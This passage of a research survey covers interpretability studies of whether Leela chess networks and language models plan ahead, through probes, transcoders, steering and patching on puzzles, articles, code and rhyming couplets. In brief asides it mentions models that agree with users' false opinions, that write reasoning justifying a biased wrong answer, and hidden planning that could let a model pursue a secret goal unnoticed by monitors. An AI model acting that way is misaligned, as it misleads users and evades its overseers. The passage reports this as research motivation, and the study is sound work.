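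Leela's evaluation of the position is another possible reason for doubt. If Leela had found a forced win, we might expect it to predict one, but its average estimated chance of winning was only 21.6% on forgotten puzzles, compared with 63.0% on solved ones. The estimate for forgotten puzzles rose to 75.6% once the correct move was on the board. Sandmann and colleagues explain the low initial figure by comparing it with the average value of the positions after each legal move, weighted by the probability Leela gives that move. This average was 23.0%, close to the initial figure. A low evaluation can therefore reflect the moves Leela is likely to play, so it doesn't show that the earlier layers missed the win, but it isn't independent evidence that they found it either.

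Zeroing the one weight in L12H12 lowers the probability of the queen capture on f1 from 5.8% to 1.0%, so information about the later move does affect the output. But Leela doesn't choose the capture with or without that weight. Correctly reading the mating line with a probe, and confirming by intervention that the line influences the network, would therefore not be enough to predict Leela's move. The move depends on whether the line's influence outweighs everything else that affects the output.

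### What displaces the winning move

Sandmann and colleagues attribute the override to a learned preference for safe play. To measure this preference, they use Stockfish 8, a version from 2016 that evaluates positions with hand-written terms for concepts such as king safety and threats. For each term c and each layer, they calculate the change in c that the layer's move probabilities would produce on average:

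preference for c = Σ (probability of move m) × (c after m − c before m)

Suppose a sacrifice lowers the safety of the player's own king by 30 points and a quiet move raises it by 20. A layer that gives the sacrifice 80% and the quiet move 20% has a preference of −20. If the final output gives them 10% and 90%, its preference is +15.

In 10,000 positions from games between chess programs, Leela's early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The late layers shifted towards protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. In forgotten puzzles, Leela replaced the solution with a quiet move 68.3% of the time.

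The shift and the override could occur in the same layers without one causing the other, so the researchers steered the network against the preference. For each concept and layer, they calculated how to change the hidden states to increase the full network's preference for that concept. They averaged the result over positions and squares to get one vector, then added it to or subtracted it from the hidden states on all 64 squares. The most effective intervention weakened Leela's preference for reducing the opponent's threats. They applied it after layer 13, with a vector half as long as a typical hidden state there, which is a substantial change.

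On 10,000 general puzzles, this steering raised the share that Leela solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, far more than random vectors did. To avoid overstating the effect, Sandmann and colleagues chose the steering strength on one half of the puzzles and measured the result on the other. With one fixed setting, Leela solved 519 more puzzles but failed 129 it had solved before. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the separate set of forgotten puzzles, which they hadn't used to choose it.

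This is good evidence that a preference related to threats contributes to the override. But steering also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that Leela had never solved at any layer, so the vector must do more than recover solutions from intermediate layers. It may make attacking moves more likely in general, and those moves often solve puzzles.

When Sandmann and colleagues steered Leela at an earlier layer, increasing its preference for exposing the opponent's king after layer 2, it solved 92.1% of the general puzzles, though it failed 186 that it had previously solved. In the forgotten puzzles that this recovered, the probability of the correct move changed little from its usual values through the intermediate layers, and about three quarters of the gain in its log odds came in the last layer. For these puzzles, the intervention seems to have weakened the override more than it strengthened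 the solution.

Training might also have rewarded the safe move, if the search that Leela learns to match preferred a move other than the puzzle's solution. To check, the researchers ran the search on every forgotten puzzle with the settings from Leela's training. On average, it put 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, so these positions would have trained Leela towards the solution if they had been in its data. In 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, the move probabilities after layer 13 were closer to the search result than the final output was. A small uncertainty remains because an earlier Leela model produced the actual training data, and its searches might have given somewhat different results.

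Sandmann and colleagues conclude that the network failed to learn its training objective in these positions. A preference for safety may be right in most games and still apply in the rare position where it throws away a win. Removing the last layer would not help overall, because across their two datasets that layer corrected about 5,500 wrong first choices and replaced about 3,800 right ones with wrong moves. The full Leela program can correct the mistake by searching. It played the right move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles when it could examine eight positions, and in 99.1% when it could examine 2,048.

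### How far the safety explanation reaches

The causal tests cover a single network. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in every other Leela network they examined, but they didn't test whether a preference for safety causes them there. They also haven't identified the attention heads or features that carry out the override.

Stockfish's terms only approximate what Leela represents, and the measure looks just one move ahead. A sound sacrifice often looks dangerous after a single move, so an apparent preference for safety could be a reluctance to sacrifice or a liking for quiet moves. Concepts that distinguished these types of move more clearly tended to steer better, with a rank correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. Three of the four safety concepts worked better than this relationship would predict, but the safety of the player's own king was only slightly better.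 The researchers count avoiding sacrifices and preferring quiet moves as part of safe play, so their explanation is broader than the word "safety" suggests.

Lin and colleagues report some separate evidence from BT4, the newer Leela network. In one position, White can checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gave this move 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Removing White's own pawn on g2, which seems irrelevant to the mate, raised the queen capture to 91.7%. When they instead switched off a feature that detects this pawn, the queen capture rose to 90.6%. From the effects on other features, they conclude that BT4 gave too much weight to defence. However, switching off the feature largely hides the pawn from the network, so the second result adds little to the first. The evidence also comes from a single position, and it doesn't show a late layer dropping a solution that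 an earlier one had found.

A similar late reversal occurs in some language models. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) applied the logit lens to models whose users asserted false opinions. In Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, support for the correct answer peaked before the last layer and then fell, but in the much larger Llama-3.1-70B it was highest at the last layer.

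## What must be shown before a readable future word counts as a plan?

In the forgotten puzzles, probes could read the winning line from Leela's hidden states, and the line influenced the output, but Leela played a different move. Whether such a line counts as a plan depends on the definition of a plan. Researchers who study language models use several definitions, so some of their disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same measurements.

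### Four verdicts on one sentence

Hanna and Ameisen explain their definition with the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". Once a model has read "The capital of Texas", it has to predict "is", but the hidden state at "Texas" may already represent "Austin", the token after that. Four standards give different verdicts on this early "Austin":

| Standard | What researchers must show | Verdict on "Austin" at "Texas" |
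|---|---|---|
| Decodability | a probe can read the later word | a plan, if the probe beats its baselines |
| Training incentive (Wu and colleagues) | the feature arose because it lowers the loss at later positions | undecided |
| Use in the present decision (Jenner and colleagues) | the represented future changes the present choice | probably not look-ahead |
| Forward and backward planning (Hanna and Ameisen) | the representation causes the later word and also words before it that suit it | probably forward planning only, so not a plan |

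A probe could probably read "Austin", although a simple table of states and their capitals would be a demanding baseline here.

An experiment on the finished model can't settle whether a feature meets the training standard, because that standard concerns how the feature arose. The early "Austin" may exist because it helps one position later, which would make it pre-caching. It may also come from circuit sharing, if the weights that retrieve the capital at "is", where it is the correct next word, also retrieve it at "Texas". The myopia gap can't settle this either, because it describes an architecture and a dataset rather than a single sentence.

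By the standard used for chess, a future word represented in the hidden state counts as a plan only if it affects the model's present choice. After "The capital of Texas", the model can choose "is" without knowing the capital. If researchers replaced the hidden state at "Texas" with one from "The capital of California", the model might go on to write "Sacramento", but it would almost certainly still write "is" first.

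Hanna and Ameisen treat these two effects as separate conditions. For forward planning, a representation in an input of n tokens must cause the model to produce a particular word or concept at position n + k, where k is greater than 1, which excludes the next token. For backward planning, the same representation must cause the model to write a context that "licenses" that word, meaning one in which the word fits. The early "Austin" could easily meet the first condition but is unlikely to meet the second.

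Other researchers use similar terms with different requirements. In *What's the plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues use "forward planning" to mean only that earlier positions encode properties of a later word. They call planning "successful" if the representation also affects that word and the words in between make the later word more likely. Ma and Rui require a causal effect on the later word but not on the words before it, so by their standard the state at "Texas" could be a planning site.

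### What loose and strict definitions miss

A loose definition of planning is too broad because it includes the model that writes even numbers and can count any lasting trace of the prompt as a plan. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, for example, use the term "short-horizon plan" for information that the prompt's hidden states share with the next few tokens.

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) separates three claims that are easy to confuse when a probe succeeds: that a hidden state contains information about a possible future, that the model worked out that future, and that the information guided its choice. In small artificial worlds, Sion looked for information about routes that a language model had not chosen. In the main test, a probe scored 2.0%, against 19.5% for a baseline that used the text and the model's choice. A follow-up showed that when there are few candidates, a probe can score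 well without reading the unchosen route, because it can identify the chosen route and infer the other by elimination.

Sion then built pairs of worlds in which the candidates had identical representations but a different unchosen candidate led further. A decoder that used only those representations and the model's choice would give the same answer in both worlds, so it couldn't be right more than half the time. The probe on the hidden states was right 52.1% of the time, which is not clearly better than chance. Sion points out that the model may still have represented the unchosen route, since another probe might have found it.

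A strict definition excludes some real preparation and can admit breadcrumbs. In the sine task, each position stores a value that later positions need but that can't affect that position's own answer. This is among the clearest evidence of pre-caching, but it fails any standard that requires an effect on the present output. A feature for "accountant" that helps the model choose "an" meets the backward condition, but it may be only a breadcrumb.

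Which error matters more depends on the purpose. Hanna and Ameisen worry that unspoken planning could let a model pursue a secret goal without alerting the people or programs that monitor its text. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*, an earlier workshop version of their work, calls the definition "stringent", and a stringent definition prevents false alarms. But it also excludes the case where a model settles on a verdict early and then writes a neutral introduction that would have been the same for any verdict. That case fails the backward condition, even though someone monitoring the model would want to know about the early verdict.

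The backward condition does capture a more troubling case, in which the expected answer seems to shape the steps that supposedly lead to it. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers biased models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified it.

### Choosing between "a" and "an"

English grammar provides a simple test of backward planning. "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an", because "accountant" follows.

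Hanna and Ameisen collected descriptions of 108 professions and 350 concrete nouns. Of these 458 nouns, 353 take "a" and 105 take "an". Before each description they placed one complete example, such as "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist", because the models didn't perform the task without one. They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so they measured recall separately for each article. Recall of "an" is the share of the sentences requiring "an" in which the model predicts it:

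| Model size | Recall of "an" |
|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | zero, since they always predict "a" |
| 4B and 8B | intermediate, rising with size |
| 14B | above 0.8 |

Recall of "a" was above 0.8 at every size. The smaller models' failures don't seem to come from an inability to produce the nouns. When the researchers supplied the correct article, models above 4B produced the expected noun more than 80% of the time, and the smaller ones had moderate success. But supplying "an" also gives the model a clue about the noun, so the result doesn't show that the small models had identified the noun before the article.

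### Finding the "accountant" feature

To see how the larger models chose the article, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders. A transcoder is a separate network that imitates the feed-forward part of one layer. It takes the same input h and computes

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

estimated output = W_dec z + b_dec

The function f sets negative numbers to zero. The Qwen-3 transcoders are trained to make accurate estimates while keeping most of z's 163,840 entries at zero. Each entry is a feature, and ideally it responds to a single concept. A sparse autoencoder also produces features, but it reconstructs its own input, whereas a transcoder predicts the feed-forward part's output from that part's input. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens it makes more likely.

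A feature circuit shows how these features affect one another on a particular input. The researchers construct it in four steps:

1. Replace the feed-forward part of every layer with its transcoder, and add back the transcoder's error so that the model's output on this input stays the same.
2. Hold the attention weights and the scaling factors in the model's normalisation steps at the values they had on this input. Each feature's input is then a weighted sum of contributions from earlier features, the input tokens and the error terms.
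3. Start from the predicted token, such as "an", and calculate how much each earlier feature contributes to it directly. Repeat this for the most influential features, up to 7,500 of them.
4. Remove minor features and connections, then group features with similar meanings by hand.

If a feature has an activation of 2 and a connection of strength 0.3 to another feature, it contributes 0.6 to the second feature's input. These contributions are exact within the simplified model, but they don't explain why attention went to particular positions, because step 2 holds attention fixed.

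In the circuit for the 14B model, the description of the job activates features for "accountant". These activate features that raise the probability of the token "an". The "accountant" features respond to the word in general and are not specific to planning.

### Removing and amplifying it

The next step was to change these features and observe the article. Hanna and Ameisen selected features automatically. A feature had to be active at "is", the last token of the input, and either promote the planned noun or have that noun in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most. They then ran two experiments:

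- Where a model had chosen the right article, they set these features to zero. This lowered the probability of "an" in sentences that required it.
- Where a model had chosen the wrong article, they multiplied the features' activations by five. This greatly increased the probability of "an" where it was correct, with slightly larger improvements in the larger models.

Neither change had much effect on sentences that required "a". As a control, the researchers changed the same number of randomly chosen active features. Setting these to zero occasionally did harm, but amplifying them didn't help the models choose correctly.

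The model had about as many active planning features on sentences that required "a" as on those that required "an". But "a" is so common that the model chooses it without help from the noun. The same kind of representation can therefore meet the backward condition for "accountant", where it helps the model choose "an", and fail it for "biologist".

Amplification also worked in the 4B and 8B models, which suggests they have the same mechanism but don't activate it reliably. When these models failed on "an", far fewer planning features were active than when they succeeded. The two smallest models had few active planning features in either case, while the 14B model had many even when it made a mistake.

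These experiments mainly test the backward condition, because they measure the article and not whether the model goes on to write "accountant". In another experiment, the researchers amplified the planning features while the models continued children's stories. The models often wrote the planned noun, which is some evidence for the forward condition.

### Is the article really part of a plan?

The "accountant" feature might raise the probability of "an" directly, because the vector it adds to the hidden state happens to resemble the one that produces "an". If another mechanism promoted both "a" and "an", this resemblance would be enough to favour "an".

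Hanna and Ameisen tested this by repeating the interventions while freezing the model's other features, so that the change could affect the output only directly. The effects were much weaker. Removing the planning features did less harm, and amplifying them lowered the probability of the correct article about as often as it raised it. Most of the original effect must therefore pass through other features, such as those that promote "an". The story experiment also suggests this, since the models seldom wrote "a" or "an" before the planned noun. The planning features seem to influence the article mainly where the sentence already needs one.

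A second objection is that the model may treat "an accountant" as one unit that spans two tokens, and starting a familiar phrase would hardly be planning. The paper's reply uses another task, with inputs such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". The correct continuation is "is", because "1" follows, and it's much less plausible that the model has stored "is 1 dog" as a single unit.

This task had 360 examples, with answers from 1 to 8. Every model could predict "are". On "is", the two smallest models failed, the 4B model scored just below chance, and the models from 8B upwards made no errors. Removing features for the planned number lowered the probability of "is", and amplifying them raised it. As in the article task, freezing the other features weakened these effects, but by less.

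The smaller models could still do the subtraction. When the researchers supplied the wrong verb, these models still produced the right number, writing phrases like "there are 1 dog". The 14B and 32B models often changed the number to suit the verb and tended to write "1" after "is".

The reply deals well with the objection about fixed phrases but leaves some doubt about what the model represents. In this task "1" is the only answer that takes "is", so a feature for "1" may only represent that the subject is singular. That information helps the model predict the present token and follows from text it has already read. The feature meets the two conditions if it also causes the later "1", but it is a modest kind of plan.

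The results were weaker in Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender. After a description of a sea animal with eight tentacles, for example, the model should write "el", because "pulpo" (octopus) is masculine. Recall of the feminine "la" never exceeded 0.6, and changing the planning features had little effect. The models had few planning features in this task, and some of those features represented the English word, which has no gender. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that Qwen-3 may not be good enough at Spanish.

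A small test in Chinese went better. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, much like "head" in "four head of cattle". Using ten sentences, the researchers suppressed the features for one sentence's noun and amplified those for another's. The measure word changed as expected in 20% to 52.2% of cases, and the rate was generally higher in larger models. Freezing the other features roughly halved the effect. The mechanism is therefore not limited to English, but how well it works depends on the language and the task.

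### Does planning start at 1 billion parameters?

Maar and colleagues found an effect on articles in much smaller models. For 20 pairs of nouns that take different articles, such as "eye" and "heart", they wrote questions that suggested one noun or the other. They then steered the model at a single token, using 1.5 times the difference between the average hidden states at the end of the two sets of questions. This changed both the noun and the article before it in all 23 models they tested, which ranged from 1 to 32 billion parameters. They conclude that implicit planning is universal among these models.

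This experiment and the Qwen-3 one measure different things, so their results can both be true. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a model chooses "an" correctly by itself, while Maar and colleagues tested whether pushing a model towards another noun makes the other article more frequent. A model can respond to such a push even if its own representation of the noun is too weak to overcome the preference for "a".

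The steering vector may also contain more than the noun. Questions about an eye and questions about a heart require different articles, so their average difference could include a direct preference for "an" over "a". In that case the vector would change the article without any planning. Freezing later features, as in the transcoder experiments, would help test this.

Neither experiment shows long-range planning, since the article comes directly before the noun. Hanna and Ameisen also looked for features that promote a specific word several tokens in advance, and amplified them while models continued children's stories. Sometimes the text led up to the word, as in "had a recurring dream". But even with the 14B model, only about 10% of outputs were coherent, contained the word and led up to it. On rhyming couplets, the Qwen-3 models showed forward planning but little backward planning.

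### Planning and improvisation in code

Nainani and colleagues also require a causal effect on the words before the planned one, but their criteria differ in ways that change the verdicts. They require a change in the next token and in at least one token between it and the planned word. The "accountant" feature can't meet this requirement when the model predicts "an", because there is no token between the article and the noun (if "accountant" is a single token). But they accept any change in the intermediate words, whether or not those words suit the planned one.

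The early "Austin" fails their test too, because suppressing it would probably leave "is" unchanged. Their procedure would label it improvisation, but that label fits poorly because the model had the word ready one token early.

Testing every feature would be impractical because a 100-token prompt in Gemma-2-2B gives about 42 million combinations of layer, feature and position. Nainani and colleagues first find a circuit of 20,000 to 30,000 features that accounts for most of the model's next prediction. From this circuit they keep the features that promote a later word, suppress them in groups, and trace successful groups back to the earliest position that matters.

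One of the programming tasks gives a result much like the one for "a" and "an". The model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element and had written "sorted(marks". It then wrote a comma to introduce the sorting rule, "key=lambda x: x[1]". When the researchers suppressed features that promote the later "1", the model closed the bracket instead, so the program sorted by the first element and failed its test. The comma therefore seems to depend on what the model will write several tokens later.

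Some cases were too ambiguous to classify, for two reasons. Sometimes the planned word was already in the prompt, so a feature for it might only have been tracking existing text. In other cases the intervention produced nonsense, such as a long run of quotation marks, so the planned word could have disappeared because the model had stopped working. The 13 planning tasks are about half of those with a clear verdict but only 22% of all 60 tasks.

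Nainani and colleagues also compared the instruction-tuned model with its base version, which has not been trained to follow instructions. The base model solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. In one failure, it had features for two competing continuations of a formula, and suppressing the features for the wrong continuation led it to the correct answer. They conclude that instruction tuning improves planning but doesn't create it. However, they chose only tasks that the tuned model could solve, and the planning tasks may be harder than the improvisation tasks. Tuning had no consistent advantage in the Qwen-3 family, where base models were slightly better at choosing "an" and tuned models were better at choosing "is".

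The two groups also seem to disagree about how large a model must be to plan, since Nainani and colleagues found planning in a model with 2 billion parameters, while Qwen-3 1.7B never chose "an". This is partly because Nainani and colleagues count a task as planning if any prediction in a whole program meets their criteria, whereas the article task measures how reliably a model makes one particular choice across many sentences. A small model can fail the article task and still plan occasionally. But with so many features and positions to search, some may meet the criteria by chance, and a control with random features would help show how many.

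## Do language models use a rhyme that can be read before the line is written?

In the tests with "a" and "an", the planned noun comes directly after the word it affects. A rhyming couplet leaves more room for planning, because the model has to write several words before it reaches the rhyme. If the first line ends in "fright", the second should end in "night", "light" or another word with the same sound, and the words before it have to lead up to whichever one the model uses. Researchers can change the required sound by changing one word of the first line, which produces well-matched pairs of prompts for patching.

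A model could improvise the second line of the couplet, starting with any suitable words and then looking back at "fright" near the end to pick a rhyme that fits. Or it could choose "night" before starting the line and write towards that word. Both methods need the sound of "fright", so finding that sound in the hidden states is not by itself evidence of a plan.

### The "rabbit" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

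In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, using a transcoder with 30 million features. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continues "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Much of the circuit ran through the line break, the token between the two lines. There, before the model had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". These features later promoted "rabbit" as the last word. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to improvise, with features for sound and meaning combining at the end of the line to produce "rabbit".

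Three experiments on the model itself support this account:

- At one token at a time, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from another poem. This changed the last word only when they did it at the line break.
- The "rabbit" features also helped produce "like", by way of features that are active before comparisons. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model chose a transition that suited "habit" instead.
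- They injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases.

The first two results meet Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for forward and backward planning, because the same features affected both the last word and the words leading up to it. The third shows that injecting a feature is often enough to determine the ending. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, injecting the "green" feature made Haiku write "Upon the meadow's verdant green", even though "green" doesn't rhyme with "light". This result doesn't show how often Haiku plans without an injected feature. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the transcoder may have missed some, or that the model doesn't always plan.

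Another limitation is that the test of different positions used features that are active at the line break, so it can't rule out that other features at the end of the first line matter too. Maar and colleagues point out that Lindsey and colleagues did not analyse the hidden states there. Outside researchers can't do this analysis because Anthropic has not released the model's weights.

### Steering the rhyme in open models

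Maar and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in the 23 open models they also used for their experiment on articles. These come from four families: Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3. The researchers chose ten groups of rhyming words, such as those ending in "-ing" or "-ight", and had a language model write 105 first lines for each. They used 85 of these lines to calculate steering vectors and the other 20 for testing. To change a rhyme from "-ing" to "-ight", they steered at a single token with the difference between the two groups' average hidden states, as in the article experiment. They then measured three things:

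1. They counted how often the second line ended in the new rhyme, as a test of forward planning.
2. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply the missing word. With no first line to rhyme with, the model should find the right sound more often than chance only if the remaining words lead up to it. This tests backward planning.
3. They measured how much steering changed the model's predictions at each token of the second line.

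Gemma-2-9B followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards rhymes in "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" instead.

Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model. In most of them, it produced the new rhyme about as often as the model rhymed without steering. This is weak evidence of planning, because changing the hidden state at a last word such as "wing" is much like replacing the word itself, and a model that doesn't plan would also rhyme with the new sound.

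The second measure is more informative. In every model, the shortened lines led to the right rhyme more often than chance, and lines written under steering did so about as often as ordinary ones. But shared topics could explain some of this. A first line that ends in "night" may lead to a second line about darkness, which makes "light" likely even without a rhyme. Steering reduces this problem because the first line keeps its original topic, though a vector averaged from "-ight" lines may also carry some of their topics.

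Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect in only two of the models, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B. In Gemma-2-9B, Maar and colleagues traced the effect to two attention heads. They ran the model without steering but replaced these heads' outputs with those from a steered run. In four couplets, this recovered 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the next word at points where the steered and unsteered lines diverged. While the model writes the second line, the heads attend to the last word of the first line and to the line break, but they affect the model's predictions mainly towards the end of the second line.

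Gemma-3-27B also uses both positions. The model could still rhyme well when the researchers blocked attention to either one, but not when they blocked both. The line break is therefore not necessary for rhyming in this model, even though changing the line break can redirect the rhyme.

Most of these experiments change the sound of the rhyme, not the particular word. Maar and colleagues also tried to steer the models between two rhyming words, "night" and "light". A vector that distinguishes them must represent more than the rhyme sound. Applying it at the line break changed the probability of a given word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B. This is some evidence that the larger model represents a particular final word in advance. However, the researchers calculated the vectors from a handful of first lines that strongly suggested one word or the other, so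 the vectors may partly represent a topic.

### Qwen-3 models rhyme late

Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen-3 models complete 985 first lines on 43 topics. The 14B model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time, and about 80% if a matching vowel was enough. For "Fury burns where calm once stayed", it wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The circuits in the larger models mostly work like this:

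1. The model begins the second line with little sign of a planned ending.
2. Later in the line, features become active that respond to the approaching end of a line of verse.
3. These features direct attention back to the end of the first line, which brings features for the "-ayed" sound to the current position.
4. The sound features remain active until they lead the model to write a rhyming word.

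Interventions confirmed the role of the features in the second step. In all but the smallest model, amplifying them early in the second line made the rhyme appear more than two tokens sooner. Suppressing them reduced rhyming accuracy below 20% on couplets the models had previously rhymed every time.

The sound features at the end of the first line still meet the condition for forward planning. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed these features and amplified those from a couplet with a different rhyme. The larger models then switched to the new rhyme up to 40% of the time. That is fairly high, given that the best of them rhymed only 60% of the time without steering.

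To test backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from both the original second line and the one written under steering, then had the steered model complete each. If the steered line led up to the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often after it than after the original line, but it produced the rhyme about equally often after both. Steering had changed the words in the middle of the line, and in the 8B and 14B models it changed them more than random sampling did, but the new words didn't make the new rhyme more likely.

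A small minority of the circuits contained features for a specific word before the model wrote it, such as "night" in the phrase "in the night". In their experiment on children's stories, Hanna and Ameisen took opening fragments of 5 to 15 tokens and amplified such features to three, five or seven times their usual activation. In one story, "She saw a cat and started to follow it" became "She saw a cat in the night". Such successes were rare, and too much amplification could force the word in where it didn't fit. These features seem to prepare short phrases rather than whole lines.

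### Readable in three families, used in one model

Ma and Rui compared what a probe can read at the line break with what the model uses. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. Each model completed 1,200 couplets. They trained linear probes on 1,000 of these to predict the last word of the second line from hidden states at different positions, and tested the probes on the other 200.

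The last word came eight tokens after the line break on average. Probes at that distance did no better than token frequencies in ordinary text, but probes at the line break in couplets did far better. In the largest models, they also did much better than probes on the words of the second line, even though those words are closer to the rhyme. For each model, Ma and Rui measured the largest gap in accuracy between the line break and the first token of the second line. In Gemma-3, this gap rose from 0.11 at 1B to 0.38 at 27B. In Qwen3 and Llama-3 models up to 8B, it was not statistically distinguishable from zero, but it was clearly positive in the largest model of each family.

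These probes may be reading the first rhyme word instead of the second. If the hidden state at the line break contains "fright", a probe can learn from its training couplets that "night" often follows. A useful baseline would pair each first rhyme word with its most common partner, but Ma and Rui compare positions with each other instead. They acknowledge that the line break may hold information from the first rhyme word that the model doesn't use later.

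The researchers tested this with activation patching on five pairs of prompts. One pair differed only in whether a character felt a sudden sense of "fright" or "fear". The researchers patched the hidden state at one position from the "fear" version into the "fright" version and checked whether the second line rhymed with "fear". One successful patch produced "and hoped that someone would appear". The other four pairs were doom and dread, bliss and joy, dark and night, and grief and pain.

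In Gemma-3-27B, patching the rhyme word worked well in the early layers, but its effect dropped sharply around layer 30. At the same depth, patching the line break began to work, and its effect peaked at 63% at layer 33. Ma and Rui call this shift from the rhyme word to the line break a handoff. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the rhyme word worked at every layer and patching the line break had almost no effect.

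Patching all layers at once gave an equally clear contrast. At the line break, it produced the new rhyme in 67% of Gemma-3-27B's lines, compared with 1% for Qwen3-32B and 2% for Llama-3.1-70B. No other model exceeded 7%. At the rhyme word, the figures for the three largest models (Gemma, Qwen and Llama, in that order) were 85%, 76% and 75%. Although the probes could read the rhyme from the line break in all three, only Gemma-3-27B relied on the state there.

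The evidence comes from five prompt pairs. Ma and Rui drew 20 lines from each pair, but these 100 lines are not independent, because lines from one pair share the same rhyme words. At layer 33, the success rate ranged from 40% to 90% between pairs and averaged 63%, with a 95% interval of 48% to 78%. Choosing layer 33 as the best of 62 layers also raises this average. But the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is too large for these problems to explain. A second experiment used steering vectors for ten rhyme groups and tested them on separate first lines. The same handoff appeared, with success rates of 85% to 95% at Gemma's line break from layer 30 to layer 40.

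### Five heads that carry the rhyme

The handoff requires attention to copy information from the rhyme word to the line break. Ma and Rui first patched individual heads at the line break in Gemma-3-27B and found no measurable effect. They then ranked the heads by how strongly the line break attended to the rhyme word. Three heads gave the rhyme word at least 95% of their attention. Patching the top one, two or three heads did almost nothing, but patching the top five together changed the rhyme in 46% of lines. All five heads are in layers 28 and 30, just before the line break takes over from the rhyme word.

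This patch replaced everything the heads wrote at the line break, including any information from other positions. A stricter method, path patching, isolates what came from the rhyme word:

1. Run the model on the "fright" prompt, but replace the hidden state at "fright" with the one for "fear". Save what the five heads then write at the line break.
2. Run the original "fright" prompt again without changing the rhyme word. Replace only the five heads' outputs at the line break with the saved ones.

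Any new rhyme must then come from information that these heads carried from the rhyme word to the line break. Path patching changed the rhyme in 57% of lines, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole hidden state at layer 33. The 90% is uncertain because both figures come from the same five pairs, and its confidence interval extends beyond 100%. Patching random sets of heads or the feed-forward parts had no effect. With 15 heads, the success rate fell to 32%.

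The experiment shows how the rhyme reaches the line break, but the heads may carry only the sound that the second line must match. Ma and Rui count a patch as successful if the new line ends in any word with the right sound. Gemma-3-27B could therefore store "rhyme with fear" at the line break and choose "appear" much later. The prompts listed in the paper also supply the first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so the patches can't show whether the stored rhyme would have influenced those words.

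The negative results are also compatible with planning. Like the line break, the first line's rhyme word comes before the second line, so Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B could choose an ending at the rhyme word and never copy it to the line break. Patching the rhyme word replaces both that word and any ending the model has chosen there, so it can't separate their effects. However, Hanna and Ameisen's circuits suggest that Qwen3 models up to 14B usually look up the rhyme sound late in the second line.

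### Smaller models and a newer one

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to repeat the "rabbit" experiment by having four open models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, complete the fourth line of short poems. In Gemma-2-2B, injecting a feature for a word such as "around" at the line break made the model start the next line with that word in 703 of 720 cases, but it didn't make the line rhyme with that word. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which keeps the poem's original rhyme. Across 8,640 steered and unsteered lines from three of the four models, Jacopin found no sign that steering at the line break redirected the rhyme.

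Jacopin selected features by the words they promote, whereas Lindsey and colleagues traced theirs back from a finished line, so Jacopin's features may have been the wrong ones. A second experiment avoids this problem by replacing the entire hidden state at Gemma-2-2B's line break, at every layer, with the state from a poem that differed only in the last word of its third line. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be chance. The two states differed, so they contained some information about the rhyme word, but that information had no detectable effect on the rhyme. Nainani and colleagues also classified Gemma-2-2B as improvising on the poem about the carrot.

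The most recent frontier model with a published result appears to be Claude Opus 4.6. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of the model to describe a hidden state in words and another to reconstruct the state from the description. At the line break of the carrot couplet, the description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They then converted the original and edited descriptions back into hidden states and added the difference between the two to the model's hidden state at the line break only.

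When the edit was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. It worked about half the time and produced some odd lines, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". This suggests that the state at the line break influences the ending in Opus 4.6, as it does in Haiku. But the experiment covers a single couplet, which had been public since March 2025. Opus 4.6 may have seen it in training, so "rabbit" could be a memorized ending. The descriptions can also contain false details, so the steering result is better evidence than their mention of a rabbit.

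### Why do the models differ?

The table compares what researchers found at the line break with the evidence that earlier words prepare for the rhyme. The percentages for Gemma-3, Qwen3 and Llama come from Ma and Rui's patches at all layers.

| Model | Information at the line break | Effect of changing it | Do earlier words prepare for the rhyme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | features for candidate words in about half of the poems | injected word ends the line in 70% of cases | yes, in the examples studied |
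| Claude Opus 4.6 | description mentions "rabbit" | new ending about half the time, in one couplet | not measured |
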